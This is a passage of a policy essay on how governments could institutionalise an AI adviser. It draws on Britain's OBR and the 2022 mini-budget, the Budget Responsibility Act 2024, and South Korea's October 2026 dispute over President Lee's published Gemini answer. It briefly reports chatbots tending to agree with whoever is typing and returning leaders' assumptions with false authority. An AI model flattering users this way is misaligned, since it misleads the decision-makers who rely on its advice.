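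No OBR forecast accompanied the announcement. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, later wrote that the office had sent Kwarteng a draft on 6 September, his first day in the job, and had offered to update it for the new policies. Kwarteng did not take up the offer. On 8 September, he dismissed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official.

The pound fell to a record low of about $1.03 on 26 September. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent in less than a week. Many pension funds had borrowed against such bonds and had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds, and eventually bought £19.3 billion.

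On 3 October Kwarteng dropped his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. Truss dismissed him on 14 October and restored the corporation tax rise. Three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the remaining tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. In November Hunt published his own plans with a full OBR forecast.

It is hard to know how much of this the missing forecast caused. Interest rates were rising in many countries, and Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to the pension funds' forced sales. A forecast would have shown a large increase in borrowing, which investors might have disliked just as much. But without one they had to guess the size of the increase, and they knew the chancellor had chosen not to publish an estimate.

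A government that ignored its AI adviser would face much less pressure than one that went without an OBR forecast. Investors expect the forecast and notice when it is missing. Nobody outside the government would be waiting for the adviser's comments on a railway, so the law would have to create that expectation.

### The Budget Responsibility Act 2024

In 2022 the law required the OBR to produce at least two forecasts a year, but a chancellor could announce large measures without one. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 requires the Treasury to ask the OBR to assess "fiscally significant" measures before the government announces them. The Charter for Budget Responsibility sets the threshold at 1 per cent of GDP in any financial year, or roughly £30 billion. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have been well above it. Temporary measures in response to an emergency are exempt, so the help with energy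 bills might not have needed an assessment.

If the Treasury does not ask for a report, the OBR must tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it considers the measures significant, and must prepare a report as soon as it can. It cannot block the announcement, and the Act sets no penalty for a chancellor who goes ahead. The Act relies on embarrassment and on the certainty that an assessment will eventually appear.

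The government commissioned forecasts for its budgets of October 2024 and November 2025, so the OBR did not need to step in uninvited. The Act may have helped, but a Labour government that had often attacked Truss's budget would probably have commissioned them anyway. The threshold also excludes many important decisions. In July 2025 ministers dropped most of a plan to save about £5 billion a year on welfare, and no full OBR forecast included the change until November.

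Evidence from other countries is encouraging but not conclusive. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues studied such fiscal councils for the International Monetary Fund, using data from 2016, when nearly 40 existed. Countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and to comply better with their own fiscal rules. However, governments that already worry about deficits are more likely to set up a council, so the council may not account for all of the difference. A government that resents its council can also disable it. Hungary's council lost its staff at the end of 2010, less than two years after it began work.

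### South Korea's president asks Gemini

In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, consulted an adviser and published the answer, but he chose the adviser, the question and what to publish.

The dispute concerned two agencies that had replaced the country's prosecution service on 2 October, one to investigate serious crimes and one to prosecute them. On 20 October the head of the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting. Earlier governments had kept such officials away because they might have to investigate the president or a minister. In the 25 years from 2000, no prosecutor-general attended and the police chief attended only three times, according to Guancha's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in South Korea's Chosun Ilbo.

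Lee replied to his critics the next day with a post on X titled "I asked Gemini". *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) translates part of the post, which called the demand to exclude the agency heads "a sophistry that directly denies the president's administrative oversight authority". The Korean news site Insight quoted more of the answer, which cites Article 66 of the constitution and Article 11 of the Government Organization Act, under which the president supervises all central agencies. According to the answer, excluding the agency heads would turn the investigators' offices into a sanctuary beyond democratic control.

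Opposition politicians then asked Gemini questions of their own. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, collected their results:

- Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party, the main opposition, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality. By his account, Gemini warned that it could make their independence look compromised.
- Yoon Sang-hyun, from the same party, told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance "inappropriate".
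- Na Kyung-won, another member of the party, published an answer that presidential supervision could threaten the investigators' neutrality. She accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".
- The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked about Lee's own criminal trials, which have been on hold since he took office. He reported the answer as "Of course they should resume."

Kim also played a recording at a party meeting of Gemini's voice saying that AI cannot replace acts of government, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. Lee Ki-in of the smaller Reform Party asked where the president's aides had gone, leaving him alone with a chat window, and suggested that someone take away the president's phone (inews24).

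Lee defended himself on 22 October, saying he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic facts and logic, not because he lacked the answer. He argued that keeping agency heads out of public meetings would not make them neutral, and that supervising state affairs was his "right and duty". He had already promised not to direct individual investigations. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that Lee had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. Sung also pointed out that Lee had made the same argument at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October, eight days before the post, according to Segye Ilbo's *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐…* (2026).

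The dates support Lee's account, since he had been asking for wider attendance for months. But they make the post look more like a search for an ally than a request for advice. Publishing an answer that calls the other side's argument "sophistry" goes beyond checking which law governs Cabinet meetings and takes part in the debate. The president knew the tool was fallible. Guancha reports that in April he had told the head of Google DeepMind that Gemini sometimes gives answers that miss the question.

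### Which differences a custodian could remove

The politicians got different answers partly because they asked different questions, but even the same question could get different answers. A HuffPost Korea reporter asked Gemini how to view the agency heads' attendance in light of the constitution and the Government Organization Act. The first answer gave arguments for and against. The reporter restarted Gemini and asked the same question again, and the second answer condemned attendance as close to a "poison clause" that would disable the investigators' political independence.

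An adviser with a fixed configuration and a complete public transcript would remove or expose several causes of such differences:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Two runs of one question gave a balanced answer and a hostile one. | Fix the random choices, or run the question many times and report all the results. |
| Model and version | "Gemini" is the name of a family of models that Google updates. | Publish the exact model and keep it fixed. |
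| Memory | A chatbot may adapt its answers to what it has stored about the user. | Switch memory off, or give everyone the same notes. |
| Selection | A politician can ask five times and post the best answer. | Publish every attempt. |
| Hidden context | News reports quoted Lee's answer at length but not his question. | Publish the whole conversation. |
| Framing | One person asks about the president's powers, another about public confidence. | A transcript exposes the framing but does not change it. |

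Fixing the random choices makes an answer repeatable but not representative. If half of the possible answers are balanced and half are hostile, a fixed setting picks one answer and gives it to everyone every time. The custodian could instead run the question 50 times and publish a summary. If 27 answers gave both sides, 19 advised against attendance and 4 supported it, for example, no politician could honestly claim that Gemini had settled the matter.

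The framing of a question would matter even if the model always gave the same answer to the same question. Lee's published answer is about whether the president has authority over the agencies, while Kim Jae-won asked whether using that authority in this way could damage trust. Both answers can be correct, because an invitation can be lawful and unwise. Lim (2026) similarly argues in *Stop saying these things about AI* that a chatbot's answer could not end the dispute, because the dispute mixed constitutional interpretation with political prudence. He adds that models tend to agree with the person typing unless that person pushes them to object.

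*What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) describes the danger as AI returning leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". An unaltered model can do this as easily as an altered one, so attestation would not prevent it.

Some of the disagreement was about facts, which readers could have checked. According to Lee's answer, the rules on Cabinet meetings let the heads of important agencies attend. Chosun Ilbo asked Gemini whether it was right for the two agency heads to attend, and got the answer that such officials do not, in principle, attend. The text of the regulation would settle most of this. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson recommends going back to the sources, because even when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe that its answer came from that source.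 A custodian could require the adviser to quote the relevant clause and link to it.

### Private advice

Lee's critics could test his claim only because he had made his use of Gemini public. By contrast, when President Trump was asked in September 2026 how he used AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that", according to *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026). Lee's openness brought him days of ridicule, so other leaders may well decide that it is safer not to disclose how they use AI.

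Freedom-of-information requests have so far revealed little about how ministers use chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, especially Claude, for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including one about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

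The Wildberger case shows how easily private use can escape a rule about official use. A minister who thinks through a reform with a chatbot one evening and presents it to officials the next morning has taken advice on government business. But the conversation may be on a personal account, and the minister may sincerely regard it as private thinking.

A chatbot's warnings can also get lost before a decision is made. In April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind the Trump administration's new tariffs and found that several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. If it did, such warnings did not prevent the tariffs.

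### Which safeguards would still work

No realistic law can stop a minister from consulting another AI on a phone or calling a friend who always agrees. Some safeguards still work when this happens, because they apply to the decision and to the official adviser's record. The others work only on systems that the state controls.

| Safeguard | Enforceable when ministers have phones? | Effect of secrecy |
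|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult before certain decisions | Yes. The custodian's log shows whether anyone asked. | Only a committee with security clearance can check secret decisions. |
| Neutral questions | For the official adviser only | The standard questions can stay public even if the answers are secret. |
| Publication of the advice | For the official adviser only | Publication may have to wait for years. |
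| Duty to explain departures | Yes, if someone outside the government knows the advice | The public cannot tell that the minister departed from it. |
| Limits on buying other systems | On official devices and budgets only | Secret contracts are harder to check. |

#### A duty to consult

The 2024 Act is a good model because it has a clear trigger and a fallback. A similar law might require the government to consult its AI adviser before approving any project above a certain cost, and again if the forecast cost rises by more than a tenth. The rail project would then return to the adviser even if the minister didn't want to consult it again. The law should count related projects as one, so that nobody can avoid the threshold by splitting a project.

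A monetary threshold would not have covered Lee's decision, which cost almost nothing. The list of triggers would also need to include certain types of decision, such as changes to the independence of bodies that can investigate the government. These types are harder to define than sums of money, so the custodian and the government will sometimes disagree about whether a decision belongs to one of them.

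If the government did not consult the adviser, the custodian could itself ask the adviser about the announced plan and send the answer to parliament. This would be much easier for the custodian than for the OBR, which normally gets ten weeks' notice of a budget, because an AI adviser can respond in minutes. But that speed would also let an office settle on a plan, consult the adviser only an hour before the announcement and truthfully claim to have obeyed the law. The law should therefore require the office to consult the adviser some days before the Cabinet decides, and the ministers' papers should include the answer.

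#### Neutral questions

The custodian could write a standard set of questions for each type of decision. For the Korean dispute, they might have been:

1. Which laws and regulations govern who attends Cabinet meetings, and what exactly do they say?
2. What is the best argument for having the heads of the two agencies attend, and what is the best argument against?
3. If they attend, what would protect investigations of the president and ministers?

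The president's office and the opposition could each add questions, which would appear in the transcript beside the standard ones. People will disagree about whether a given wording is neutral, but bias is easier to see when the same adviser has answered both sides' versions.

The questions should leave out names wherever possible. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the foundation's supposed change of mind as a reason for doubt, while many people would find an argument more convincing if it had persuaded an opponent. Officials may not expect this, and some official guidance encourages them to include details such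 as which minister a briefing is for.

AlgorithmWatch supports advice that officials try several prompts for any one task. Bryson goes further, consulting several independent models, preferably from different countries, when an answer is not immediately evident. Seeking second opinions this way becomes adviser shopping if an official reports only the favourite answer instead of all of them.

#### Publication, now or later

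Publishing advice immediately puts the most pressure on a minister to take it seriously, but it may also make the minister reluctant to ask. A minister considering cancelling a railway would not want contractors to read the question the next morning. For such questions, the custodian could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the transcript immediately and the text after, say, two years. A parliamentary committee could read the text in the meantime.

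Britain's 2025 budget shows how a dated record of advice can help voters judge a minister's claims. On 4 November the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave a speech that prepared voters for tax rises and stressed a gloomier forecast for productivity. After the budget, the OBR told the Treasury Committee that the forecast it had sent her on 31 October, before counting new policies, showed her meeting her main borrowing target with £4.2 billion to spare. Critics accused her of exaggerating the problem. She replied that £4.2 billion was too small a margin and that she still had other policies to pay for. Because the OBR disclosed the forecast and its date, voters could argue about the same numbers and knew what she had been told before she spoke.

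The OBR also accidentally made its forecast available online that month, shortly before her budget speech, and Hughes resigned within days. A custodian that let a cabinet's secret questions out early would probably lose the cabinet's trust altogether.

#### A duty to explain

A minister who departs from the advice could be required to publish a short statement of the reasons. Britain already has something similar for human advice. If the top official in a department believes that a project would waste money, they can ask the minister for a written direction to proceed. If the minister gives it, the project goes ahead, but the direction goes to the public auditor and is normally published.

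For the railway, the minister might write that the forecast is now a third over budget, that cancelling would waste most of what the government has already spent, and that two towns have no other way to get a fast connection. The adviser may have underrated the last point. The explanation is useful even if the minister is right, because an audit office can reread it when the next forecast arrives.

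The minister could ask a chatbot to write the statement, but ministers' staff already write such documents, and what matters is that the minister signs it and has to defend it in parliament. Requiring an explanation for every minor doubt the adviser raised would do more harm, because offices would soon produce standard paragraphs that nobody read. The duty should apply only to serious objections to the decisions on the list.

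#### Limits on buying other systems

A government can refuse to pay for rival advisers and block them on official computers. US agencies removed Claude from theirs within days of the president's order. But the chatbots on ministers' phones are cheap or free, so a ban on buying them would mainly affect junior officials, who follow the rules. It would also take away legitimate second opinions. It makes more sense to forbid officials only from putting secret papers into systems the government has not approved. Bryson notes that anyone who uses AI on sensitive matters must think about espionage, which ministers have their own reasons to worry about.

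### Why a weaker adviser invites bypass

People usually abandon a tool that has fallen behind without being told to. Redbox, a chatbot the British government has since retired, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. Officials moved away from it partly because Microsoft had made Copilot Chat freely available to many departments. They had no objection to Redbox's advice, but Copilot Chat was more convenient.

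A custodian faces the same competition, with the added disadvantage of an older model. Models with public weights are the easiest for it to inspect, attest and keep on its own machines. In late 2026, however, the best of them are some months behind the leading commercial models, and approval adds to the delay. If the best public model is six months behind, the audit takes three months, and the custodian replaces the model once a year, the adviser is nine months behind on its first day and 21 months behind on its last. Replacing it every three months would reduce the second figure to 12, but the auditors would have to work continuously.

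The best public models also come from Chinese developers, and some cabinets would find that hard to accept even if the custodian ran them on its own computers.

A minister will quickly notice if the official adviser is weaker than the AI on their phone. The adviser may miss a recent court ruling or take three attempts to produce a usable table, while the AI on the phone does both correctly. If this keeps happening, the minister has an honest reason to stop using the adviser. An office that only wanted to avoid objections can give the same reason, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is the real one.

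An older model is good enough for some tasks, such as detecting that a forecast exceeds its approved budget or that a plan omits the cost of land. The custodian could test the adviser and the leading commercial models on realistic plans with planted errors, and publish the scores. If the adviser finds 85 of 100 errors and the best commercial model finds 88, a minister would struggle to justify calling the adviser useless. If the adviser finds only 60, the complaint is fair, and the custodian should get a better model, perhaps a leading developer's with encrypted weights.

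Unlike an AI on a phone, the custodian's adviser can also read the confidential cost forecasts, old Cabinet papers and audit reports that officials are not allowed to upload elsewhere. A slightly weaker model that has read the rail contract may well give better advice than a stronger one that has not.
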